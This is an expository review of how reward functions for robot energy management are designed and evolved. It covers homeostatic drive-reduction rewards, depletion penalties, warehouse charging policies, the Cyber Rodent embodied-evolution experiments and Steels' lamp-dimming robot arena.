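Researchers at the University of Tsukuba in Japan used energy balance to evaluate the behaviour of outdoor robots. Their robot measured the current flowing into and out of its battery to calculate how much energy each action consumed and generated, and it chose among strategies accordingly. They suggested that energy balance could be a universal evaluation function for a robot. Measuring current is practical because nobody has to predict how much energy driving over grass or uphill will use. However, the group's description includes no results, and the robot's only aim was to maintain its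 energy. A robot judged purely on its energy balance would probably find a good place to gather energy and then move as little as possible. Batteries also return slightly less charge than they take in, so a robot scored on raw current would raise its score slightly each time it drained and recharged its battery.

Many drone projects use only the spending half. In *UAV-Assisted Resilience in 6G and Beyond Network Energy Saving* (2025), each drone stands in for mobile phone masts that are switched off, and its reward is

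ω₁ × coverage − ω₂ × (energy used ÷ maximum energy use)

with ω₁ much larger than ω₂. This teaches economical flying. It gives no credit for recharging, and if ω₂ were too large the drone would do best to stay still and transmit nothing.

### Drive reduction

All of these formulas treat more charge as better, or at least never worse. Animals don't treat food that way, and a theory of animal motivation supplies an alternative. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that a need such as hunger creates a drive, and that animals learn whatever behaviour reduces it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a reward for reinforcement learning:

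r = D(before) − D(after)

D is the drive, which grows with the distance between the body's current state and its set point, the desired state. For a battery with a set point of 0.8, the drive could be D = (0.8 − E)². Charging from 0.2 to 0.3 then gives a reward of 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11, while charging from 0.7 to 0.8 gives 0.01 and charging from 0.8 to 0.9 gives −0.01. The robot's incentive to charge therefore weakens as the battery fills, and it has a reason to leave the charger before the battery reaches 1.

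Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to the set point as it can. Starting from a drive of D₀, and ending at the set point,

sum of discounted rewards = D₀ − (1 − γ) × sum of discounted drives

D₀ is fixed, so maximizing total reward minimizes total drive. The proof requires γ < 1. At γ = 1 the last term vanishes, and the total depends only on where the animal starts and finishes. Between the same two states, a policy that nearly starves the animal on the way therefore earns the same total as one that keeps it fed. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as an explanation of why animals discount the future.

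When a robot also has a task, adding drive reduction to the task reward can give strong immediate signals about charging while hardly changing which policy is best. Drive reduction is potential-based shaping with −D as the potential, but again without the factor γ. Omitting γ leaves a penalty of (1 − γ)D per step, which is one hundredth of the drive at γ = 0.99. The robot cannot gain reward overall by draining and refilling its battery, because the loss comes first and discounting shrinks the gain that follows.

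Adding a charging bonus to a drive-based reward makes the robot charge past its original set point. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a constant T to the reward for eating, whatever the animal's need. They show that, with a squared drive, this has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the amount of energy in one helping. If the robot gains 0.05 of a battery per charging step, a bonus of only 0.02 per step raises its effective set point by 0.2, from 0.8 to a full battery. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, animals offered the tasty food settled above the original set point and ate more in total.

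They also argue that a learner with this reward stays out of danger without having to experience it. Their simulated agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down at a time. In a million steps it never strayed more than 40 units away, because it had usually learned that deviation brought negative reward before it got far. This would answer Wawerla's worry that a robot must run low to learn what running low means, but it relies on the agent being able to step back at any moment. A robot away from its charger can't do that, because its energy level falls with every step until it gets there.

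There is some evidence that the difference in drive is a better training signal than its alternatives. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several rewards for keeping a simulated body in balance and found that this one performed best. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) trains agents on the same difference multiplied by a constant, in settings where some agents can also observe a partner's internal state. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) both recommend rewards based on internal state for future robots, but they propose this as a research programme and do not base it on robot trials.

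### Penalties for depletion, and the sign problem

A designer can also leave charging unrewarded and penalize the robot by P for running flat. This targets the event that matters and gives a robot with a healthy battery no extra reward to collect. But the robot learns nothing from the penalty until it has run flat, probably many times. The penalty's size also matters. If a trip would bring in 5 cans and carries a 1% chance of depletion, a penalty of more than 500 is enough to make the robot refuse it.

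A graded penalty gives earlier warning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through an example of a drone with 18% of its battery left and a charger 35 metres away. Each option's score is the expected reward over the next several steps minus λ × energy risk, and moving to the charger scores higher than serving more users. The example is only an illustration, and somebody still has to choose λ, which sets how much weight energy risk gets.

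A penalty for running flat deters the robot only if it outweighs the future negative rewards the robot would avoid. Suppose the robot receives −0.5 for every step of operation, perhaps because the designer wants it to hurry, and no other reward. At γ = 0.9, operating forever is worth −0.5 ÷ 0.1 = −5. If depletion ends the episode, everything after it counts as 0, so the robot does better to run flat unless the penalty exceeds 5. At γ = 0.99, the penalty would have to exceed 50. Theile's drones had the same problem at a high γ.

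If every step instead gives a reward of +0.5, the preference reverses, because operating for ever is worth +5 and depletion forfeits it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version of this for idealised agents. It treats death as a state that gives zero reward for ever, and shows that the agents avoid death if their rewards are positive and seek it if their rewards are negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these two tendencies survival bias and termination bias. They can also distort learning before the robot has found a good policy. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) explains that when rewards are always negative, a learner is drawn back to whatever ended its earlier episodes, even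 if that was a failure.

A steady positive reward stops robots from running flat on purpose, but it makes longer operation valuable in itself. At γ = 0.99, a robot that earns 0.5 per step for running has 50 points of discounted future reward to lose. It should turn down an errand worth 2 cans if the errand carries a 5% risk of depletion, because the expected loss is 2.5. With only the task reward, the robot would protect its battery only so that it could collect more cans.

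*Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested how large such a reward should be, though for staying upright rather than staying charged. It trained a simulated two-legged walker with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 for each step it stayed upright, then measured its walking without the bonus. A bonus of 1 clearly worked best. With no bonus, the walker had trouble discovering a basic gait. With a bonus of 5, it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of its reward.

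Another solution is to prevent the robot from avoiding later penalties by failing. *Continuous World Coverage Path Planning for Fixed-Wing UAVs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalizes a simulated aircraft for the power it uses and rewards it only once, for finishing its survey. If the aircraft leaves the map or enters a no-fly zone, the simulator returns it to its previous position and gives it the same penalty as its tightest permitted turn, so breaking a rule never spares it the energy penalties for the rest of the flight. A designer could treat battery depletion similarly in simulation, or penalize the robot for all the steps it avoids by running flat. In the example above, that penalty is exactly 5, and any larger penalty makes staying charged the better choice.

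### Simulated robots with four charging stations

In *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*, Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots that had only their battery to manage. Each robot moved one square at a time on a 20 by 20 grid with four charging stations, A to D. The battery held 50 units, and the set point was 30. The study compared a slow robot that used 0.1 units per step, a regular one that used 1 and a fast one that used 3, so a full battery lasted 500, 50 and 16 steps respectively.

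The paper presents the reward as drive reduction, but the formula scores the energy level itself. Let d be the energy level minus 30. The robot received

- d, a negative number, when it was below the set point
- 1 at the set point
- −0.5d when it was above the set point

Being 10 units short reduced the reward by 10 points on every step, and being 10 units over reduced it by 5. In half of the experiments, each station also added a fixed charging bonus, called "pleasure": 3 at A, 2 at B, 4 at C and 1 at D.

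The stations either all supplied 3 units per step, or supplied 1 at A, 4 at B, 3 at C and 2 at D. Each robot trained for 25,000 episodes of at most 5,000 steps, starting from a random square with a random charge. Berto and colleagues published maps of where the robots spent their time during training:

| Robot | Equal stations | Unequal stations | Equal, with pleasure | Unequal, with pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
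| Slow (0.1 per step) | Just outside stations, mostly A and C | Near A | Inside C | A and C |
| Regular (1 per step) | Beside or inside stations | Mostly D, also B | C most, then A and B | B and C |
| Fast (3 per step) | Inside the nearest | Inside B | Inside the nearest | Inside B |

These choices without pleasure make sense. The slow robot could wait outside a station and recharge as soon as its energy dropped below 30. When the stations differed, it chose the weakest, which was least likely to overfill it. The fast robot needed the strongest station, B, because only B supplied more energy than the robot used.

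Pleasure pulled the regular robot above its set point in many tests, as Keramati and Gutkin's analysis of the constant T would predict. With equal stations, the slow robot spent most of its training inside C, which had the highest pleasure. This looks more like a failure to learn than a preference that the reward created, although Berto and colleagues conclude that the robot preferred pleasure to balance. Its reward got worse as training went on. A robot that stays in C fills its battery, loses 10 points per step for being 20 units over its set point, and gets only 4 back.

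The fast robot had the most trouble, especially from low-battery starts. With 10 units of charge it could take three steps before running out, so from much of the grid no policy could have got it to a station in time. Berto and colleagues blame such starts for the unstable rewards in training. In the final tests, they started every robot at 30 units and within reach of a station.

The reward formula may have made matters worse. When every station supplied 3 units per step, the fast robot could hold its charge at a station but never raise it. A robot that arrived with 15 units would lose 15 points per step while it stayed, a discounted total of 150 points at the γ of 0.9. If it left and ran flat, it would lose only about 96, provided the program counted the end of an episode as zero, as is usual. In theory, then, the formula penalized a fast robot with a set point of half charge less for running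 flat than for staying. The robots mostly stayed inside the stations anyway, so either they had not learned to exploit this or the program treated the end of an episode differently.

These robots had no other work, so staying beside a charger all day was the right behavior for them. The experiments therefore cannot show how keeping energy near a set point competes with doing a job.

### Charging rewards in a warehouse

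*Reinforcement Learning for AMR Charging Decisions* (Bischoff, Rinciog and Meyer, 2025) tested energy rewards on simulated robots whose job was to move pallets in a warehouse. The simulation had 40 robots, three charging stations and 89 days of real orders from a paper-products company. After each delivery, a learned policy decided whether that robot should charge, and to what level. A fixed rule sent any robot at or below 20% battery to charge, so none of the rewards were needed to keep the robots from running out of power.

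The aim was to complete orders quickly. One reward was minus the average time per order. Another was based on the number of waiting orders. A third combined the two and added a bonus for having robots free when orders were waiting. The last scored charging decisions directly. It added a reward for charging when no orders were waiting and a station was free, and penalties for charging when all the stations were busy or when it left no robot free for waiting orders.

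Bischoff and colleagues tested each policy on weeks of orders it had not trained on, with and without an extra rule. The rule called robots with more than 50% charge away from the charging stations when orders were waiting and no robot was free.

| Reward | Time per order, no recall rule | Mean battery | Time per order, with recall rule | Mean battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per order | 4,898 s | 58% | 5,027 s | 52% |
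| Waiting orders | 675 s | 67% | 602 s | 61% |
| Both, plus free robots | 589 s | 62% | 582 s | 56% |
| Waiting orders, plus charging rewards | 720 s | 80% | 582 s | 64% |
| Best hand-written charging rule | 702 s | 52% | 628 s | 49% |

The reward that measured the task most directly performed by far the worst. Its policy never stabilized during training, perhaps because one charging decision barely changes an average over thousands of orders. Leaving energy out of the reward therefore doesn't guarantee good charging, even when a rule prevents depletion and the reward measures exactly what the designer wants.

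The policy trained with charging rewards kept the batteries fullest and, without the recall rule, took longer per order than the best hand-written rule. An overly large charging bonus could explain this, but so could two differences unrelated to the reward. This policy could choose only between a full charge and none, while the others could stop at 30%, 40% and so on, and it had trained with the recall rule switched on. When the recall rule was on and cut its long charges short, it matched the best of the others.

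## The Cyber Rodent robots

In the last section's schemes, a designer chose the form and weight of the energy reward. Kenji Doya's group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) asked how such rewards could arise without a designer. The question appears in OIST slides (2017) as "What is the origin of rewards?" Animals have to stay alive and reproduce, and their liking for food presumably evolved because it helped them do both. The group built robots with the same two constraints, self-preservation and self-reproduction, and used evolution to adjust the robots' rewards.

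In an early description of the project, Doya applied the same reasoning to emotions. Hunger and pain help an individual to survive, and sexual desire and love help it to pass on its genes. Doya argues that a robot that only follows its program has no use for anything like this. It could need something like emotion only if it learns for itself and its performance affects whether it stays switched on and whether more robots of its kind follow.

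### The machine

A Cyber Rodent is 22 cm long, weighs 1.75 kg and drives on two wheels at up to 1.3 metres per second. It has a wide-angle camera, infrared distance sensors, gyros and accelerometers, and all its learning can run on its own processor. To recharge, it drives up to a battery pack on the floor, which has a coloured light on top, and latches on with a magnetic jaw. Two robots reproduce in software by facing each other and exchanging "genes", the numbers that set up their controllers, through infrared ports. In *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (2007), a doctoral thesis written within the project, Stefan Elfwing counts four of these robots.

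In one early experiment, a Cyber Rodent received a reward whenever it caught a battery pack and recharged. It began by sending random commands to its wheels and gradually learned to drive straight to the nearest pack. The researchers evolved only the parameters of this learning, such as how quickly the robot updated its estimates and how much it explored. They did this in simulation, selecting the individuals that captured the most packs after an initial learning period, and then checked that the evolved parameters helped a physical robot learn.

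*I, Rodent* (MIT Technology Review, 2004) describes two of the robots circling each other to mate, others hunting for batteries, and one sitting still. Doya called that one lazy because it spent no energy on getting a reward. Sitting still would have scored very well under a reward for saving energy, but it earned nothing because the robots were rewarded only for capturing batteries and mating.

### Embodied evolution

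Floreano and Mondada's computer tested neural networks one at a time, ranked them and copied the best. In embodied evolution, the robots meet while they operate, exchange genotypes (lists of genes) and produce offspring, without a central program that ranks them all.

Elfwing describes the experiment that introduced the method, in which eight small robots evolved to drive towards a light. Each robot broadcast its genes at a rate that depended on how well it was doing, and any robot within range could pick them up. An electrified floor supplied the power. Other evolution experiments powered the robot through a cable, because recharging interrupts an experiment for a long time. Elfwing instead made recharging part of the problem, so the robots had to find their own energy. To mate, they also had to seek out a partner and line up with it.

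Four robots are too few for a population, so each robot hosted a subpopulation of "virtual agents" (about 20 in the later experiments), which are separate controllers that take turns driving the same body. Each agent has its own genes and energy level, so one can die while the robot keeps running under another. The energy level is a number in the agent's program and may differ from the charge in the robot's battery.

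Mating was harder to learn than foraging because the robots had to reach a moving partner instead of a stationary battery. In the group's first simulated mating experiment, the robots did much better when each action lasted several time steps, which made them more predictable to each other. Elfwing later said it had been premature to conclude that these longer actions were necessary. The robots could mate without them once the group had changed the learning algorithm and, most importantly, given the robots a finer representation of what they saw.

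### Selecting robots by the batteries they catch

In the first complete version, *Biologically inspired embodied evolution of survival* (2005), the agents did not learn during their lives. The researchers trained the basic behaviours beforehand. Evolution then tuned a small network that chose among these behaviours based on the agent's surroundings and energy level. The network also determined how long an agent would recharge after catching a battery pack.

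An agent's fitness was the number of batteries it captured in its lifetime, regardless of how much charge it took from each one. A short recharge counts as much as a long one and leaves more time for the next capture, so the measure seems to favour topping up often over charging fully.

When two agents mated, each received the other's genes and estimated fitness, and each kept the genes of the best partner it had met. The researchers compared this with ordinary central selection. Agents evolved under central selection, which rewarded only captures, captured more batteries. Agents that selected each other mated more often, which gave them more chances to spread their genes.

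After these simulations, the researchers moved the genes from 40 simulated generations into three physical robots and continued evolution on the hardware for about 10 more generations. Average fitness rose significantly on all three robots. The researchers call these hardware tests preliminary, and the number of robots and generations was small.

### A controller that learns and evolves

The group's next version removed the explicit fitness score. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2007), in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, which a journal published in 2011, had agents learn their behaviours from scratch in every generation. An agent's energy level when it mated set its chance of producing offspring. Elfwing and Doya (2014), in *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, used the same framework and describe the controller in detail. It repeats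 these steps every 240 milliseconds:

1. The camera gives the distance and direction of the nearest battery (blue), the nearest robot's tail-lamp (green) and the nearest robot's face (red).
2. A network with five inputs adds them up, each multiplied by an evolved weight. The inputs are a constant, the energy level, and the closeness of the battery, the tail-lamp and the face. If the sum is above zero, the mating module takes control of the robot. Otherwise the foraging module does.
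3. The chosen module selects an action from the angle and distance to its target. The mating module approaches a face if it can see one, and otherwise waits and keeps track of the other robot's tail-lamp.
4. The module receives a reward of 1 if the robot has just captured a battery or mated successfully, and 0 otherwise. It also receives an evolved shaping reward.
5. The module updates its estimates.
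6. The energy level drops by a fixed amount, or rises if the robot has captured a battery. An agent whose energy runs out dies and leaves its subpopulation.

The update in step 5 uses a standard method called Sarsa. The module holds an estimate of the future reward that each action will bring in each situation. After taking an action, it computes

reward + γ × (estimate for the next action)

and moves its old estimate part of the way towards this sum. A capture first raises the estimate for the last move before the battery, then for the move before that, until the robot can head for a battery from across the arena.

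Each agent has 51 genes. Five are the weights of the network in step 2, 42 define the shaping rewards, and four determine learning parameters. After mating successfully, an agent can't select the mating module again until it catches a battery or a fixed time passes. So the designers built part of the alternation between mating and foraging into the rules.

### Where energy enters

The reward for catching a battery is 1 whether the agent is almost empty or almost full. A fixed reward like this could make the can-collecting robot visit its charger even when it doesn't need to.

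The Cyber Rodents avoid this because the five evolved weights determine the choice between foraging and mating, and those weights do not change during an agent's life. The reward affects only how the foraging module learns to catch a battery. Suppose that, for a certain view of a battery and a tail-lamp, the weighted sum is 2E − 0.8, where E is the energy level. The agent then waits for the other robot if E is above 0.4 and otherwise goes for the battery. A bigger reward per battery would not change that threshold.

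The network that chooses the module takes the agent's energy level as an input, so the agent can respond to it. Selection favors agents that respond well, because an agent dies when it runs out of energy, and one with more energy is more likely to produce offspring each time it mates.

The fitness figures allow a rough calculation of what energy is worth. Elfwing and Doya explain that an agent's offspring come from two sources, those in its own subpopulation, which depend on its own energy level, and those in its partner's, which depend on the partner's. The numbers they report fit a simple product:

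offspring ≈ matings × (own energy level + partner's energy level)

In a population of their own kind, agents that always put batteries first mated about 10 times, at an average energy level of 0.81. At 1.62 offspring per mating, that gives 16.2 offspring, the same number Elfwing and Doya measured. One extra mating therefore adds about 1.6 offspring. An agent that mates ten times would gain as many by having an energy level 0.16 higher at every mating.

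Because the formula multiplies matings by energy, an agent that never mates has no offspring, however full its battery is. The penalty for mating with an almost empty battery is milder, because the agent's genes can still spread through its partner's subpopulation.

### What evolution did to the rewards

The shaping rewards were potential-based, which leaves the best policy unchanged, so evolution could speed up a module's learning without changing its goal. This is a sensible safeguard, but it means the experiments answered only part of Doya's question about the origin of rewards. People chose the two rewards of 1, and evolution added only the shaping rewards that guided the robots toward them.

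Those hints helped much more with mating than with foraging. *Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence* (Doya and Taniguchi, 2019) shows reward functions from 40 generations of simulated evolution. In its plots, the time per battery ranges from 35 to 40 steps across different foraging rewards, while the time per mating ranges from 56 to 130 steps. In the 2014 experiments, cutting the average time needed to mate by one step brought roughly one more offspring.

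Elfwing and colleagues found that evolution soon eliminated random exploration in both modules, so that agents always took the action with the highest estimated value. Good shaping rewards had apparently made it unnecessary to try things at random. The agents that mated most tended to have genes that spread credit for each reward over fewer earlier steps. This is also consistent with good shaping rewards, which let an agent learn at once whether it is getting closer to its goal and so reduce the need to trace a success back to its causes.

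Over 20 simulated runs, selection through mating did about as well as central selection, and better in the early generations. The researchers then transferred the best simulated solutions to two physical Cyber Rodents. Both robots learned to forage and mate about as well as simulated robots did under the same conditions. In a separate experiment, the results from a physical robot with evolved foraging rewards also matched the simulation. These tests are good evidence that the learning works outside the simulator, although they did not repeat the evolution in hardware.

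### The problem of the real battery

Elfwing's thesis cites a 2005 demonstration by Doya and Eiji Uchibe in which four Cyber Rodents kept going as a colony for hours. Evolution had tuned the additional rewards for three basic behaviours.

Recharging from loose battery packs was a real achievement for the Cyber Rodents, but it does not show that they had learned to manage their batteries. At the end of the thesis, Elfwing lists two main obstacles to running the whole evolutionary system on the physical robots, which are the time it takes and the difficulty of keeping the internal batteries charged for long enough. Elfwing writes that the simplest solution to the charging problem would be to program the recharging in advance, citing Doya and Uchibe's work. The colony therefore probably recharged by a fixed scheme. Elfwing found this unsatisfactory because robots meant for studying survival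 ought to learn or evolve their own upkeep. The group planned a second generation of hardware that would make it easier to monitor the battery and control recharging.

The virtual energy level was much easier to manage. In the 2014 simulation, capturing a battery raised it immediately, and a new battery appeared elsewhere in the arena. The agents needed time to find batteries but not to charge from them, even though evolution had tuned recharge time, among other things, in 2005. Floreano and Mondada's experiment had made the same simplification, which Godzik and colleagues later removed.

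### Foragers and trackers

Elfwing and Doya's 2014 study is the most detailed account of how evolution divided time between getting energy and another activity. All its experiments were simulated. Four robots shared a 2.5 by 2.5 metre arena with an even number of batteries, from 4 to 16. Each robot hosted 20 agents, for a population of 80. An agent controlled its robot for three periods of 400 time steps, 288 seconds in all, with randomly chosen companions each time. The researchers ran evolution ten times for each number of batteries, for a total of 70 runs of 1,000 generations each.

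Almost all the evolved agents went for a battery if they saw only a battery, and tried to mate if they saw only another robot's face. They differed when they saw a battery and the back of another robot. Agents of one type, the foragers, always took the battery. If their energy was high enough, the trackers followed the tail-lamp and waited for the other robot to turn round.

Elfwing and Doya classified each agent by the energy level above which it would wait, averaged over 676 combinations of distances to the battery and the tail-lamp. By this measure, 33 of the 70 final populations consisted of foragers, 28 of trackers, and nine of a mixture. Mixed populations were rare but did well, and were the best for four of the seven numbers of batteries.

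The clearest mixture evolved in an arena with only four batteries:

| | Foragers | Trackers |
|---|---|---|
| Median energy level needed to wait for a mate | 1 | 0.40 |
| Share of life spent foraging | 77.5% | 57.6% |
| Share of life spent waiting | 0.6% | 21.5% |
| Average energy level when mating | 0.81 | 0.77 |

A threshold of 1 means a forager practically never waits. The trackers spent a quarter less time foraging than the foragers did, but their energy level at mating was only 0.04 lower. Most of the foragers' extra foraging added very little energy, perhaps because a battery can't be charged beyond full.

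Both types kept a large energy reserve, unlike Floreano and Mondada's best robot, which reached its charger with its battery almost empty. Among the Cyber Rodents, any increase in charge improved the chance of offspring, and agents mated when their batteries were around four fifths full. This graded benefit may well have shaped their behaviour more than the threat of dying when the battery ran out.

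### Why the two types coexist

To find out why foragers survive when waiting uses so little energy, Elfwing and Doya mixed the two types in fixed proportions and repeated each mixture 100 times.

Foragers mated only about 10 times among other foragers, because they didn't wait for each other. When 87.5% of the population were trackers, foragers mated almost 13 times. The trackers adjusted their paths to the foragers, so the foragers could keep collecting batteries and mate when a tracker came face to face with them. Elfwing and Doya therefore describe the foragers as parasitic. Trackers mated 12 to 13 times whatever the mix of the population.

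Foragers had slightly more energy, so by the formula above they could mate about 2% less often than trackers and still have as many offspring. Their advantage shrinks as they become more common and have fewer trackers to exploit. The two types had equal numbers of offspring when foragers made up about 25% of the population, or one forager and three trackers in a group of four robots.

The 25% figure is an estimate from these mixing experiments. In the last generation of the original run, 10 of the 80 agents (12.5%) were foragers. The trackers had begun to split into two types: 46 waited at energy levels above about 0.22, and 24 waited only above about 0.48. With all three types present, selection was weak between 12.5% and 25% foragers, so chance could easily shift the population within that range. Elfwing and Doya identified two stable mixtures of the three types, both with about 25% foragers.

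The result also depended on the genetics. The five genes for choosing a module were next to each other at the start of the genotype, and only 0.8% of offspring would inherit a mix of them from both parents. Elfwing and Doya say that more mixing could have prevented two separate types from lasting. Doya and Taniguchi later summarized the types as if they differed only in how charge affected their behavior. They describe foragers as mating only when fully charged, but foragers in the 2014 study mated whenever they saw a face and refused only to wait.

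With more batteries in the arena, robots had more energy when they mated and produced more offspring. Elfwing and Doya found no effect of battery density on which strategy evolved, although scarcity might be expected to favour foragers, or to favour trackers because there was less to collect. Ten runs per density may be too few to show a modest effect.

Even late in evolution, a few agents caught no batteries and never mated, usually because they got stuck in a corner and did not learn to leave it. Evolution could continue without them because the other agents produced enough offspring, but someone who owned only one robot would have to pull it out of the corner.

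### Evolving the whole reward

The main rewards of the Cyber Rodents came from their designers. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, removed that help in a new simulation. Agents moved around a flat arena and gained one unit of energy for each piece of food. They spent energy at every step, and more of it when they moved with greater force. An agent's reward was

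w₁ × food eaten + 0.01 × w₂ × force of movement

and both weights started near zero. Low energy and old age raised the chance of dying, and high energy raised the chance of having a child. A child received 40% of its parent's energy and a slightly altered copy of the two weights, and had to learn its behaviour from scratch. There was no fitness score.

After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, w₁ was positive in nearly all agents in all five runs. A reward for eating had evolved from birth and death alone. The weight on movement became slightly negative in three runs, which makes sense because movement uses energy. But in the other two it became strongly positive, so these agents were rewarded for using energy.

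A designer thinking in terms of energy balance would not have rewarded movement for its own sake. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that this reward helps newborn agents by making them explore more, so they find their first food sooner. Agents in the standard arena lived 6,310 steps on average and updated their policy once every 1,024 steps. A typical agent therefore had time for only about six updates, which supports this explanation. The same reward would waste energy in an adult that already knew how to find food, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that rewards may need to change with age.

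They also varied how hard it was to find food:

| Arena | Average life (steps) | Food eaten per step | Weights that evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,310 | 0.0010 | Food positive, movement strongly positive or slightly negative |
| Larger, so food is sparser | 5,718 | 0.0008 | Much the same, movement slightly lower |
| Smaller, so food is denser | 120,668 | 0.0045 | Food slightly positive, no trend for movement |
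| Food clustered in the centre | 74,318 | 0.0039 | Almost no change |
| Food cluster moves between corners | 6,794 | 0.00096 | Food positive, movement mostly negative |

Where food was easy to get, agents survived with almost any reward, and selection hardly improved the rewards. The useful rewards evolved where most agents died young. A designer wants to avoid both weak selection and extinction, but the range of conditions between them was narrow. When Kanagawa and Doya doubled the energy that movement used, the population died out in all ten test runs.

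A follow-up study, Kanagawa and Doya's *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), simulated prey that ate food and predators that ate prey. The rewards of both now included evolved weights for seeing members of either species. Prey often evolved a negative reward for seeing a predator, which Kanagawa and Doya interpret as fear. In two of the five standard runs, however, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing a predator, together with a strong reward for staying near other prey. Movement was rewarding for prey in every run, as it had been in two runs of the earlier study. For predators, which caught food less often, movement was rewarding in some runs and penalized in others.

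The study's control experiment is more relevant to robots. It replaced the predators with fixed pits that drained 10 units of energy from prey on contact, out of a usual reserve of 10 to 20. The prey did not evolve an aversion to the pits. Their reward also had no term for energy, so losing it carried no direct penalty. A designer who leaves energy rewards to evolution can't assume that it will penalize every serious drain on the battery.

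### Survival first, work later

In the survival experiments, the Cyber Rodents had no assigned job and spent their time foraging and mating. A simulated side experiment, about learning to divide a task into parts, did require the robot to carry a battery pack to a nest. Mating competed with foraging for time, as a job would, but selection acted directly on offspring, so agents that neglected mating disappeared from the population. Nothing in these experiments would remove an agent that neglected a task for an owner, such as collecting soda cans. Doya's early account said that practical uses such as housework were unlikely in the near future, and compared watching the robots evolve to a hobby, "some kind of high-tech bonsai art".

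Doya and Taniguchi argue that agents should first acquire the ability to survive and reproduce, and that people should then teach them tasks with additional "social rewards", much as they train animals or educate children. To gather data about everyday life, they suggest using smartphones, either fitted with minimal actuators or carried around by their owners. They extend the idea to software, where a program would survive if people kept using it and reproduce if its copies multiplied. They admit that this approach is indirect for any well-defined task, but expect it to produce more flexible agents. They also hope that a basic drive to survive would spare programmers from specifying rules such as not destroying oneself.

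Under the proposal, the designer would still have to decide how large to make the social reward for collecting cans, since it would have to compete with batteries and mates, which generations of selection have made rewarding. Doya and Taniguchi do not say how to set it.

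## Self-sustaining robots that also have a job

A robot that already keeps itself running will do a job only if the job helps it keep running, or if its designer gives the job some other weight against upkeep. Either way, the design determines how much charge or operating life the robot gives up for a little more work. Designers have set this rate in, for example, the wiring of an arena and the electronics of a robot that runs on dead flies.

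### Lamps that drain the charger

Around 1990, the AI researcher Luc Steels and David McFarland began to rebuild Walter's tortoises at the Free University of Brussels, using Lego and digital electronics. The new robots could find a charging station by its light and slide into it. Steels (2003), in *Intelligence with Representation*, recalls the problem that a robot could run for ever by staying in the station, so it had no reason to come out.

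Steels and McFarland gave their robots a job by adding boxes with lamps inside, which ran off the same supply as the charging station. When every lamp was fully lit, the station had too little power to recharge a robot. A robot could dim a lamp by knocking against its box several times, but the lamp slowly brightened again. A text published by Ars Electronica (1995), an Austrian media-art festival, calls the lamps parasites. Constructor University's *The Robot Ecosystem*, a page on the work of Andreas Birk, who later developed the arena further, describes them as a working task "which is paid in energy".

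The robots attacked lamps without any instruction in their program to do so. Steels (1994), in *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents*, explains that all the behaviours ran at once and each added its own amount to the speed of the two wheels. Attraction to yellow light drew the robot into a box, the bumper reflex backed it off, and the attraction drew it in again until the lamp dimmed. Parking worked in much the same way. The robot drove towards the station's blue light, hit the side, retreated and tried again until its charging rods touched the station's contacts.

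Two internal quantities determined which light attracted the robot more strongly. One grew as the battery emptied and strengthened the pull of the blue light. The other grew when the robot still needed charge but the station had little available, and it strengthened the pull of the yellow lights. The robot stood still only while current flowed into its battery, so it needed no rule for when to leave the station. Once the battery was nearly full, or the lamps were drawing too much of the current, the robot resumed its normal forward motion and drove out.

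The can-collecting robot recharges so that it can collect more cans, whereas in Brussels the work was a means of getting more charge. How much charge the work yielded was a physical property of the arena, which its builders set by choosing how much current each lamp drew and how fast it recovered. Dimming a lamp that drew more current yielded more charge.

### Unequal shares of the work

The robots still had to learn how much work to do, because nobody could predict exactly how the batteries would behave or how long a trip to the station would take. In an experiment that Steels describes, each robot had a "work" parameter that set how strongly it was drawn to the boxes. If its battery was full and the station still had energy left, the parameter went down a little for the next cycle. If it ran short of energy while recharging, the parameter went up.

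A robot with this rule works only as much as it needs to keep its battery charged, so it would not keep the lamps dark all the time, even if its owner wanted that. The owner could get more work out of the robots only by making it harder for them to stay charged, for example with lamps that drew more current.

When two robots learned in the same arena, they sometimes settled on splitting the work equally, but in other runs one robot did twice as much as the other. Steels traces this to a feedback loop. If robot A happens to work slightly less, robot B finds less energy at the station and works more. That leaves more energy for A, which then works even less.

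The learning rule does not correct this inequality, because each robot responds only to the energy it finds and cannot tell who did the work. As a simplified example, suppose that 12 dimmed lamps per cycle provide exactly enough power for both robots. Both get enough whether each dims 6 lamps or A dims 4 and B dims 8. The inequality does have a limit, because if B worked itself to exhaustion, A would soon run out of power as well.

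Steels had foreseen a worse version in 1994, in which one robot sits on the charging station while the other dims lamps until its battery runs out. He intended to prevent this by making it impossible for one robot to survive alone, so that each had to let the other charge now and then. A robot could make a sound to signal that it needed to charge, or switch off the station's light to hide it from its partner. Yet he also reports that the finished system "works with one agent as well as two". He may mean only that the behaviours worked, not that one robot could survive alone, since the robots he describes were Lego prototypes and he was still building a sturdier version that could run for days. Even a robot that needed a live partner could still let that partner do most of the work.

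A later version of the arena included a "head", a camera on a motorised mount. It could see well but could not move to the charging station, so it had to cooperate with the mobile robots and could not free-ride. Constructor University notes that a many-player prisoner's dilemma can model the arena. Each player in such a game gains by leaving the work to others, but all of them do better if everyone works than if no one does.

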